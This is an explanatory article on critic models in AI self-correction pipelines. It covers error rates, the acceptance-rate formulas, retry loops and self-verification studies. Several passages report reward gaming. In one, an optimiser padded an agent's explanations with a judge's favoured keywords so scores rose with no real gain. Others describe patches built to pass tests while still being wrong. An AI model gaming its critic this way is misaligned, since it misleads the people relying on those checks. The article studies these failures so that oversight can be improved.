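# When one critic model decides: hidden failures in AI self-correction pipelines

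## What a critic does in a self-correction pipeline

In a self-correction pipeline, an AI model called the generator produces output, and a model called the critic comments on it, scores it or approves it before anyone uses it. The critic may be a second model or the same model given a different instruction. Developers use these pipelines to write software, answer questions, clean training data and train new models. The critic's approval is often the last check, so no later step catches the critic's mistakes.

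*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software team at OpenAI that works this way. Its product has about a million lines of code, all written by Codex, the company's coding agent. An engineer describes a task in a prompt. Codex writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents for further reviews, responds to their comments and repeats the cycle until every reviewing agent approves. People may look at the change but don't have to, and Codex often merges its own work into the product. The team merged roughly 1,500 changes in five months, starting with three engineers.

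### The loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form of the loop, in which one model fills every role. The model first writes a draft. A second prompt asks it to criticise that draft and gives a few examples of useful comments, which point to a particular phrase and propose a particular fix. A third prompt asks for a new draft based on the model's comments, and includes the earlier drafts and comments so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (four at most in these experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score.

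Under that second stopping rule, the critic ends the process as soon as it finds nothing wrong. On maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the share of problems solved rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. About a quarter of the first drafts were wrong, so even if every complaint was about a wrong draft, the critic approved about three quarters of the wrong drafts. The same model improved far more when writing sentences that had to contain up to 30 given concepts, where its score rose from 44 to 67. A missing word is much easier to spot than a bad step in a calculation. When an outside source told the model which maths answers were wrong, its gain in maths grew to 5% or more.

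### History

OpenAI trained critique models to help people as early as 2022. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that the models' comments helped readers notice flaws in summaries, and that larger models could use their own critiques to improve their own summaries. Self-Refine and Reflexion, which both appeared in March 2023, needed no person in the loop. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that retries a task until an evaluator accepts the result, carrying written notes on its failures from one attempt to the next. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) then introduced CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 trained to find errors in code for human reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that by late 2025 an OpenAI model reviewed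 every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company, and that the reviewer and the author were the same Codex model.

### Four uses of a verdict

The harm from a wrong approval depends on what the pipeline does with it. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected coding agents' attempts to fix issues in open-source software. One faulty attempt concerned Django, a framework for building websites, which was accepting values other than true and false in a certain kind of database query. The agent added a test and a guard that lets through only values found in the pair (True, False). The patch edits the right place and looks complete, but Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through and the project's official test fails.

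If a critic in a revision loop approves a patch, the loop stops and the patch ships. A wrong rejection leads to another round of work instead. Shinn and colleagues prefer wrong rejections to wrong approvals because an agent that gets a false alarm may work out that the test was at fault and keep its code, whereas after a false approval it submits the code immediately.

Other pipelines have the generator make many attempts and use the critic to pick one. If the critic picks the Django patch, it may discard a correct solution that the generator had already found. The critic's choice can matter a lot. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, a perfect selector choosing among the attempts of every system on the leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks, according to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). Ordinary judges miss some of these solutions because they often give a good attempt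 and a bad one the same score.

A critic can also filter training data. If it approves a faulty patch, the patch joins the training set as an example of a good answer, and the mistake stays in the data after the pipeline is gone. Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time. McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to find hundreds of them in ChatGPT training data already rated "flawless".

Finally, the verdict can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the critic approves the Django patch, the model learns to write more guards like it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that a standard training method amplifies whatever the critic accepts, including wrong approvals. Constitutional training,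 in which a model criticises and ranks outputs by a written set of principles, combines several of these uses.

### Load-bearing critics

A critic is load-bearing when no later step would catch its wrong approvals. One way to test this is to suppose the critic approved everything and look for a later step that would catch the mistakes. A critic can be load-bearing for some kinds of mistakes and not others. At OpenAI, for example, automatic checks would still block a change that broke the product's architectural rules, but a change that followed the rules and did the wrong thing would probably reach users before anyone noticed.

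*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a model at the web company Vercel that reads each proposed change and labels it high or low risk. Low-risk changes can merge without human review. If the model labelled every change low risk, two fixed rules would still require human review of changes that touch 100 or more files and changes to protected parts of the code. Engineers might also notice a problem, since they chose to review 43% of low-risk changes, though 70% of these reviews contained no comments. Beyond these checks, Vercel had planned to end the experiment if engineers undid more than 5.1% of changes, three times the usual rate, or if rollbacks of the live site passed 7.2 a week.

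Neither alarm would go off for an error that causes no visible damage. Engineers reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review, which is a good record for low-risk work such as styling and documentation, as far as reverts can measure it. The human review that the model replaced was often minimal, with people approving more than half of all changes without comment.

### Why the failure stays hidden

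Engineers tend to measure a pipeline's success by the critic's own verdicts. The critic has approved most of the outputs from a revision loop and all of the examples in a filtered data set. During reinforcement learning, engineers watch the critic's average reward. If the critic grows more lenient, both the approval rate and the average reward rise.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial systems that rewrote their own prompts to raise a judge's score. In one, the judge gave weight to certain keywords when it graded an agent's explanations. The optimising model rewrote the prompt so that the agent wrapped every explanation in stock phrases full of those keywords. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which was indistinguishable from real progress in the judge's scores, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not change.

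In another of Wahi's cases, the failure came from a missing judgment rather than the critic's approval. An optimiser replaced a judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 is close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. A human audit caught it. Vercel's pipeline handles this situation more safely by sending the change to a person when its model returns no valid label.

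Wahi later added a step that re-runs the test cases after each approved change. Over roughly fifty rounds, the step reversed six changes that the critic had approved, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Without the re-run, the records would have listed all six as approved improvements.

### Two kinds of error

A critic can approve wrong work or reject correct work. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with Gupta and Joshi's figures for a language model checking answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each row adds up to 100%.

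| | Critic approves | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Right approval: 83.8% (the true acceptance rate, *s*) | Wrong rejection, or false negative: 16.2% |
| **Output is wrong** | Wrong approval, or false positive: 33.6% (the false acceptance rate, *f*) | Right rejection: 66.4% |

This critic leans towards approval, which is more common than leaning towards rejection. Among the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models, 60–65% of errors were acceptances of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an exception, a maths reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

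Some researchers count down the columns instead, grouping programs by the critic's verdict, and the two methods are easy to confuse. Shinn and colleagues had their agent write its own tests, then measured how many of the programs that passed were wrong. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 1.4% were wrong, and the loop raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. The wrong approvals that Shinn and colleagues blame can't explain this drop, because approving a bad first draft leaves the score unchanged. The loop can do worse than no loop only if it breaks working programs. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed the tests were correct, and sending them back for revision gave the model a chance to break them.

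Whether it is worse for a critic to reject good work or approve bad work depends on what happens next. Vercel tunes its model to flag too much code rather than too little, because a false alarm only leads to an unneeded review, while a miss lets risky code ship unread. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) recommends the opposite priority for scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare and experts examine whatever the critic approves. In that setting, a wrong rejection may lose the only valid solution, which is worse than wasting an expert's time on an invalid one. Accuracy is a poor measure when valid solutions are this rare. If one candidate in fifty is valid, a critic that rejects everything is 98% accurate but finds no valid solutions.

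### Critics with and without outside evidence

Some critics judge an output using only their own knowledge, while others can consult an external source such as a test run, a search engine, a proof checker, or a reference answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, sorts self-correction systems by this difference. One reason developers use critics that only read the output is that they need fewer resources. Running code can mean preparing a separate environment for each task, as *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) explains, and the results can be brittle. Critics that don't run code avoid this setup, but may respond more to the code's style than to whether it works.

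An intermediate kind of critic can read a reference solution and the tests but can't run them. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) examined one as a possible source of cheaper training feedback. Some of the critic's errors came from assuming what a function did without tracing it, and others from guessing a library's behaviour from its function names. It also sometimes spotted a real difference between two patches but wrongly dismissed it.

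Guo and colleagues measured the value of evidence by keeping the reviewing model fixed and changing the information it received. They used 122 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve software issues, 90 of them defective. Given an organised summary of each patch and its possible omissions, which had not been independently checked, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the good ones. Given the official test results, it judged all 122 correctly. The far smaller Llama-3.1 8B, given the same results, rejected 98% of the defective patches and none of the good ones. On an earlier set of nine incomplete patches, Llama had approved all nine when given only the code change.

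Official test results nearly give the critic the answer, and a working system would not have them, so Guo and colleagues present the comparison as an upper bound. When they replaced the official tests with automatic error checks and model-written tests, the pipeline caught 76% of the defects but also rejected 66% of the good patches. A failed test was a fairly good reason to reject a patch, since it correctly indicated a defect 82% of the time. But only 30% of passed tests correctly indicated a sound patch, and about a quarter of all the patches were sound, so a pass gave the critic almost no reason to approve.

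Evidence from a program still tends to be more reliable than a model's judgment. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of grading 120 attempts by AI agents to operate desktop software. A program that read the application's state agreed with human graders on 113 attempts, while a language model given the agent's record and screenshots agreed on 95, partly because a near miss can look right on screen.

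Programs make errors too, though, and the kind of error depends on what they check. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. Software tests tend to accept wrong code instead, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software issues. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

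## What acceptance rates reveal and conceal

The acceptance rate is the easiest number to collect from a pipeline because the software already has to act on every approval. It depends on both the generator and the critic, and it can stay the same while the share of mistakes among approved outputs quadruples.

### The formula

Suppose a share *p* of the generator's drafts is correct. If the critic's true and false acceptance rates are *s* and *f*, correct drafts that pass make up *p*·*s* of all drafts, and wrong drafts that pass make up (1 − *p*)·*f*. The acceptance rate *a* is their sum:

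*a* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Dividing the second part by the total gives the share of errors among accepted outputs:

error share = (1 − *p*)·*f* / *a*

Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and its critic has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20. Out of 100 drafts, the critic approves 76 of the 80 correct ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Its acceptance rate is 80%, and 5% of the accepted drafts are wrong. A program that ignored the drafts and approved 80% of them at random would approve 64 correct drafts and 16 wrong ones. The acceptance rate would still be 80%, but 20% of the accepted drafts would be wrong, the same as with no review.

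The first critic's 80% acceptance rate matches the share of correct drafts only by coincidence, though an engineer might find the match reassuring. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its acceptance rate overstates the generator's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. A judge that approves everything has a 100% acceptance rate regardless of the generator's accuracy.

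In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models translate logic problems into programs, run them through a solver, and revise the programs until the model itself decided to pass the result. Across 1,000 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 98.9% of its results and DeepSeek R1 passed 93.8%, but 5% of the results Gemini passed were wrong, compared with 14% for DeepSeek R1.

### Discrimination and rubber-stamping

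The two critics in the example differ in discrimination, or *J*, which is *s* minus *f*. The careful critic has a *J* of 0.75 and the random one has a *J* of 0. A perfect critic would score 1, and a critic that approved wrong drafts more often than correct ones would score below 0.

The acceptance formula can be rearranged as *a* = *f* + *p*·*J*. Here *f* is the acceptance rate if every draft were wrong, and *J* determines how much the rate responds to quality. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the critic's error rates hold steady, the acceptance rate changes by *J* times the change in the generator's accuracy. A 10-point improvement in accuracy therefore raises the careful critic's acceptance rate by 7.5 points and leaves the random critic's unchanged.

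Rubber-stamping means approving most outputs with little regard for correctness, so the acceptance rate is high and *J* is near zero. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a good critic will also approve nearly everything from an excellent generator.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge comments that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges came close to rubber-stamping, approving more than 96% of the valid comments but rejecting fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge exactly at those limits has a *J* of 0.21. Because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, this judge would approve 94% of all comments and give the right verdict 91% of the time. But 6% of the comments it approved would be invalid, only slightly below the 7.5% before review.

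Accuracy is misleading when either valid or invalid outputs are rare. A judge that approved every comment would be 92.5% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge that caught the most invalid comments, rejected 53.5% of them and approved 83.8% of the valid ones. Its *J* of 0.37 is well above 0.21, but its accuracy works out to only 82%. Collot and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of choosing one of three judges to rank several models. Choosing by a rescaled version of *J* found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% when choosing by accuracy.

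*J* is also an average, so a critic can score well on it while failing on a few tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training against software tests that accept too many wrong solutions but still separate right from wrong overall. The average figures looked harmless, but the wrong approvals clustered on particular tasks. Inspecting the tests could have identified those tasks in advance.

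### Retrying until the critic approves

Many pipelines respond to a rejection by asking for another draft. This changes the error share even if neither model changes, because tasks differ in difficulty.

Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of drafts correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. The critic again has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20. On the first pass it accepts 57.5% of the drafts, and about 17% of those are wrong. If the generator then produces fresh drafts for each rejected task until the critic approves one, every task ends in an approval, and about 34% of the approved outputs are wrong. The table shows this process for 100 tasks.

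| Attempt | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 47.5 | 10.0 | 17% |
| 2 | 42.5 | 85% | 8.8 | 6.7 | 43% |
| 3 | 27.1 | 97% | 3.2 | 4.7 | 60% |
| 4 and later | 19.2 | over 99% | 6.7 | 12.5 | 65% |

The critic is as lenient on the first attempt as on the third. When it approves an answer to a hard task, that answer is wrong 65% of the time, regardless of the attempt. But easy tasks are usually approved early, which leaves a larger share of hard tasks for later attempts, and from the third attempt on, the pipeline accepts more wrong outputs than correct ones. Retrying solves about 19 more tasks than a single pass, but it also adds 24 wrong answers to tasks that would otherwise have stayed visibly unsolved.

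The example probably makes the critic look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes the same error rates on easy and hard tasks. One critic in the results that Gupta and Joshi collect wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Replacing the uniform 5% with those rates raises the error share after unlimited retries from 34% to 40%.

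Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones through repeated attempts. They used the standard HumanEval and MBPP tests as the critic and much larger test suites for the same problems as the reference check. For one problem, a model had to write a program that returned only the positive numbers in a list. Its program also rounded fractions to whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

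Weaker models produced more of these wrong programs that passed. Even with unlimited retries, many of these models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the gap would have been invisible if they had used the standard tests both to select programs and to grade them.

They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. The tasks did fall mostly into easy and hard groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, they estimated that 58% of the tasks were easy, with 87% of drafts correct, and the rest were hard, with 13% correct. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs.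 With these values, the formulas above give an error share of 16% after one pass and 28% after unlimited retries.

The error share rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also assumed that their human-written tests never rejected a correct program, an assumption that would not hold for most critics.

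### The ceiling on selection

For a single task, the odds that an accepted output is correct equal the odds that a draft is correct multiplied by *s*/*f*. On a hard task in the example, the odds of a correct draft are 1 to 9 and *s*/*f* is 4.75, so 35% of accepted outputs are correct. Raising *s* to 1 would increase this only to 36%, because the false acceptance rate *f* limits the percentage, and more attempts can't change that limit.

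Many critics give each output a score, and the pipeline approves anything above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers *f*, but it also cuts correct approvals, so the generator needs more attempts. If a stricter threshold brings the critic down to *s* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.01, *J* falls from 0.75 to 0.09, but *s*/*f* rises to 10, and 53% of accepted outputs on hard tasks are now correct. The pipeline then needs an average of 53 attempts per task instead of about four. *J* is therefore a good measure of how well approval tracks correctness at a given threshold, but a poor guide to the best threshold when drafts take little compute.

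Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far this can go. Their analysis uses the ROC curve, which plots *s* against *f* for every possible threshold. If the strictest threshold still lets some correct answers through and no wrong ones, enough attempts will bring accuracy to 100%. Otherwise there is a ceiling below 100%, which depends on the slope of the curve where *f* approaches zero. With *k* for that slope, the ceiling is:

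highest accuracy = *k*·*p* / (*k*·*p* + 1 − *p*)

A slope of 10 on a hard task gives the 53% above. Generating a fixed number of drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one leads to the same ceiling, but usually takes more drafts.

The ceiling is also hard to predict from a few attempts. Results with few attempts depend on how the critic behaves at lenient thresholds, while results with many depend on how it behaves at strict ones, so one is a poor guide to the other. Dorner and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen3 model answering school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using two larger Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, as critics. With few attempts, both critics produced the same accuracy, so they would have looked interchangeable in a short trial. With more attempts, a clear gap opened between them.

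Dorner and colleagues prove that extra attempts never reduce accuracy on a single question if the critic has a well-behaved curve. The error share rises in Stroebl and colleagues' results because they combine many tasks while the critic's threshold stays fixed, so the two findings are compatible.

### What a change in the rate can mean

A rising acceptance rate can mean that the generator has improved, that the critic has become less strict, or that the generator has learned to produce the kind of output the critic accepts.

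Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) isolated the second possibility in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. Their judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared answers about videos with reference answers, using a prompt that contained four worked examples. The researchers kept 200 answers exactly the same and changed only the examples. When two examples were approvals and two were rejections, the judge accepted 55.5% of the answers, close to the 56.5% that human reviewers accepted. When three were approvals and one was a rejection, it accepted 86%.

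Calculated from their counts of each kind of error, the share of correct answers the judge approved rose from 63% to 94%, and the share of wrong answers it approved rose from 46% to 76%. Both rose by about 30 points, so *J* barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.18. At such a low *J*, a real increase of 10 points in the share of correct answers would have raised the acceptance rate by less than 2 points, while changing the set of examples raised it by 30. The lenient set also covered a different mix of question types, which might account for some of the jump, though prompts with a single approving example also raised the rate.

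The other prompts in the experiment show the reverse problem. Three sets of examples gave acceptance rates between 55% and 58%, so the critic would seem stable to anyone monitoring only that rate, but their *J* ranged from 0.17 to 0.36.

Even when a generator really improves, the critic can catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

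Suppose a team switches from one such generator to the other, and the share of correct drafts rises from 50% to 80% while the critic still approves 95% of correct drafts. The acceptance rate rises from 64% to 93%. The error share among accepted outputs falls from 25% to 18%, so the product improves. But the critic used to halve the error share, from 50% to 25%, and now lowers it only from 20% to 18%, so the team is relying almost entirely on the generator and may not know it.

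When a generator learns which features the critic favours, the acceptance rate rises because wrong drafts become more likely to pass. The explanations from Wahi's agent, for example, gained only keywords the judge favoured. The critic hasn't changed and would still give the old drafts the same verdicts.

There are more ordinary explanations as well. The tasks may have become easier, or someone may have started counting approvals per task rather than per draft, which would change the rate in the example with retries from about 42% to 100%. A pipeline's acceptance rate also depends on whether its software treats judgments with no usable label as approvals. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of judgments had no usable label.

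### Critics that reject good work

A low acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. The generator may be poor, or the critic may be rejecting correct work. A badly designed panel of critics may also be unable to approve anything. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected. It found that 38.5% of the answers were correct, and that most of these wrongful rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

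If the pipeline simply draws a new sample after each rejection, wrong rejections mostly waste computing time. Revision is riskier because it can break correct drafts, as the MBPP results in the previous section suggest. Accuracy falls when a round breaks more drafts than it repairs:

*p*·(1 − *s*)·*d* > (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*)·*r*

Here *d* is the chance that revising a correct draft breaks it, and *r* is the chance that revising a wrong draft fixes it.

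The strict maths reward model from the previous section, with *s* = 0.61, *f* = 0.02 and a respectable *J* of 0.59, shows how this can happen. Suppose a revision has a 30% chance of breaking a correct draft and a 30% chance of fixing a wrong one. If 40% of first drafts are correct, one round of revision raises accuracy to 53%. If 80% are correct, it lowers accuracy to about 76%, because most of the drafts the critic sends back were already correct. The break-even point is about 71%, so a critic that raises accuracy could start to lower it after a team upgrades the generator.

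The same critic would be excellent for the better generator if it were used only as a filter. It would accept about half the drafts, and fewer than 1% of the accepted drafts would be wrong.

Ishay and Lee's experiment contains a possible case of this damage. Revision raised average accuracy from 55% to 78%. But on one set of 200 problems, which asked whether a conclusion holds under at least one consistent reading of the rules, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 71% without revision to 55% with it. Two stronger models lost three or four points. Ishay and Lee do not trace the cause, but if the first drafts were about equally good in both conditions, the loop must have replaced or abandoned some correct programs.

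The pipeline's log would not show this, because it would contain a complaint, a revision and an approval, just as it would after a successful correction.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

To tell these cases apart, a team needs to run reference checks on separate random samples of the accepted and rejected outputs. Many teams check only the accepted ones. That gives them the error share, but they can't tell whether the critic is discarding good work or calculate *s*, *f* or *J*.

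In this section's first example, 5% of accepted outputs would be wrong with the careful critic and 20% with the random one. Among rejected drafts, 20% would be correct with the careful critic and 80% with the random one. Weighting the results from the accepted and rejected samples by the acceptance rate gives the share of all drafts that are correct, which can then be used to calculate both of the critic's error rates. Reviewers should not see the critic's verdicts while they check the samples. Planting known mistakes among the outputs can provide more evidence of how often the critic approves wrong ones.

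To explain a change over time, a team also needs to run the current critic on a fixed set of old outputs. If the verdicts differ from the original ones, the critic has changed. The table shows what to expect when the acceptance rate rises while the tasks stay the same.

| Cause of the rise | Share of new drafts that are correct | Verdicts on the old outputs | False acceptance rate on new drafts |
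|---|---|---|---|
| Better generator | Rises | Unchanged | Steady, or higher if its mistakes are subtler |
| Laxer critic | Unchanged | More approvals | Rises |
| Generator has learned the critic's taste | Unchanged or falls | Unchanged | Rises |

More than one of these can happen at once. A team that uses a revision loop should also keep the first drafts and compare them with the final versions, since that is the only direct way to see whether revision breaks more than it fixes.

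Error rates measured once for a critic can be used to correct later acceptance rates only while those error rates stay the same. The correction solves the formula for *p* by subtracting *f* from *a* and dividing by *J*. For the lenient judge of Ahmad and colleagues, the rates from the balanced prompt imply that about 240% of the answers were correct, an impossible result that shows something has changed. The error is harder to notice for the stronger generator in the example based on Zhou and colleagues' results, because the old rates would put its accuracy at a believable 96%, when the true figure is 80%. For critics used in training, Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs, at the start and again at the end.

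## Why models approve their own mistakes

A model can check its own work and still approve a mistake. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a maths contest. In a table tennis tournament where everyone plays everyone else once, there are twice as many right-handed players as left-handed players, but the left-handed players win 40% more games. The task is to find the total number of games. A model answered 276, which means 8 left-handed and 16 right-handed players. It then checked that 161 wins for the left-handers and 115 for the right-handers fit the conditions, and concluded that the answer worked.

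The arithmetic is right: 161 is 40% more than 115, and the two add up to 276. But eight left-handed players would take part in only 156 games, so they can't win 161. The model missed this limit both when it solved the problem and when it checked its answer, which should have been 36.

A model may approve its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it. The draft may influence the review, or the model may favour text that resembles its own. Agreeing may also be the easiest reply.

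### Early experiments

The hope for self-correction rests partly on the idea from computer science that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A standard example is graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points share one. Finding a colouring can be hard, but checking one only requires looking at each connection in turn.

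In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had models review their own answers to maths, common-sense and factual questions. Without outside feedback, the models struggled to correct their reasoning and often made their answers worse.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, ran longer loops with a 2023 version of GPT-4, on tasks where a program could check every answer. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 critiqued each of its answers and tried again until it approved one or ran out of rounds. For comparison, a program did the checking instead and reported only whether each answer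 was right or wrong. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved in each condition, followed by GPT-4's error rates as a critic.

| Task | Single attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks | Wrong answers GPT-4 approved | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 19% | 15% |
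| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97% |

Self-checking clearly hurt results in graph colouring, mainly because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. It cited connections that didn't exist, and the loop then replaced good answers with worse ones. Results fell by only a few problems each in the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld, and they improved in Blocksworld.

In the two tasks where GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, its *J* was close to zero, so its verdicts were as uninformative as if it had approved everything. Wrong approvals were a bigger problem in Blocksworld, where about a third of the plans it approved were wrong.

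### When the model lacks the knowledge

A critic without outside evidence can solve the problem again and approve the draft if the answers match. If the model solves a problem correctly 90% of the time, it will approve a correct draft 90% of the time. But suppose it misunderstands a problem and gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 10% of the time. It will then approve that wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 10% of the time, for a *J* of −0.7. Reviewing the draft doesn't help in this case, because the same gap in knowledge affects both the draft and the review.

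In a side experiment that fits this account, Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each problem 15 times and took its most common answer. This changed accuracy by no more than two points in any of the four tasks, so agreement among the model's answers was a poor guide to which were correct.

Zhou and colleagues studied 15 models on more than 4,000 problems and found that better solvers were generally better at checking answers. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, greater solving ability made little difference to checking, and on hard ones it helped only beyond a threshold.

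As problems became harder, critics rejected more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. The extra rejections would make sense if critics check a draft by solving the problem again, since a critic that gets a hard problem wrong will disagree with a correct draft.

Researchers can also test the role of knowledge by giving the critic a correct solution. In preliminary experiments for *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, to critique maths solutions. It often approved incorrect steps without showing that it understood the mathematics. When it also received a correct solution to the same problem, it could identify and fix errors it had previously approved.

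But a reference solution also reveals the final answer. In some critiques, the model approved every step and then rejected the result because it didn't match that answer. Tang and colleagues tried to filter these out before training on the critiques, by having the model check whether each critique led to a valid correction.

The SCRIT paper compared three ways to produce training examples for a critic. The model could critique a solution directly, insert an error into a correct solution and then critique the result, or critique a solution with a correct one beside it. The first two methods had limited success, so SCRIT uses the third. It removes the reference solution from the training examples so that the model learns to critique without one.

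The model critiqued and corrected new solutions before and after training on 170,000 such examples. When all the solutions were wrong, it corrected 39.7% of them before training and 50.0% after. When it revised its own solutions, the share that were correct afterward rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper by much the same group, reports that the model's first answers on the same benchmark were 64.0% accurate. So even after training, the model might have done slightly better by leaving its own answers alone.

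### When the draft steers the review

A language model's output depends on everything in its context, so a mistake in the draft can influence the review just as it influenced the rest of the draft.

Samanta and colleagues had eight models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, write solutions as numbered steps. When an answer was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked it to find the first bad step. The system then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what was left.

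In one physics problem, a model had to work out how fast some particles must travel for two thirds of them to reach a detector before decaying. At step 6, it set up an inequality backwards. When it first reviewed its work, it placed the error at step 10, so the system kept the faulty inequality and the model arrived at the same wrong answer. In its second review, it correctly identified step 6. The system removed that step, and the model took a different approach and solved the problem.

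Across the experiments, revision succeeded two to four times as often when the remaining text contained no mistake, but the difference was only about five percentage points. The models chose where to cut, and they may have found the first mistake more often in problems that were easier to fix. The comparison also measures a mistake's effect on revision, which is not quite the same as its effect on a verdict.

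Some evidence comes from models reviewing their own ordinary, unnumbered reasoning. They placed the mistake too late in 58% of cases, which means they had accepted the real mistake as sound. These comparisons relied on three other language models to locate the real mistake, and those models often disagreed about exactly where it was.

One possible remedy is to hide the draft from the model during part of the review. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about its draft, then answers each one without seeing the draft. In Samanta and colleagues' tests, the method raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy from 53% to 61% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 58% to 55%.

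### Authorship and style

A model might also be less critical of a draft because it wrote the draft itself. This is hard to test by comparing how models review their own work and work by others, because a model's own mistakes tend to be on problems it can't solve.

In the RealCritic experiments, six models reviewed their own answers and other models' solutions to maths and science problems, and they repaired far more of the other models' solutions. But half of those solutions were wrong by design, whereas most of the models had answered about 90% of the easier questions correctly, which left much less to repair.

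*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested models on the same mistakes, changing only who appeared to have made them. Models often corrected a mistake presented as someone else's but missed it in their own output, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the models had shown they could correct the mistake. A likely reason is that the example answers used in training rarely include retractions, so a model that is partway through an answer tends to carry on.

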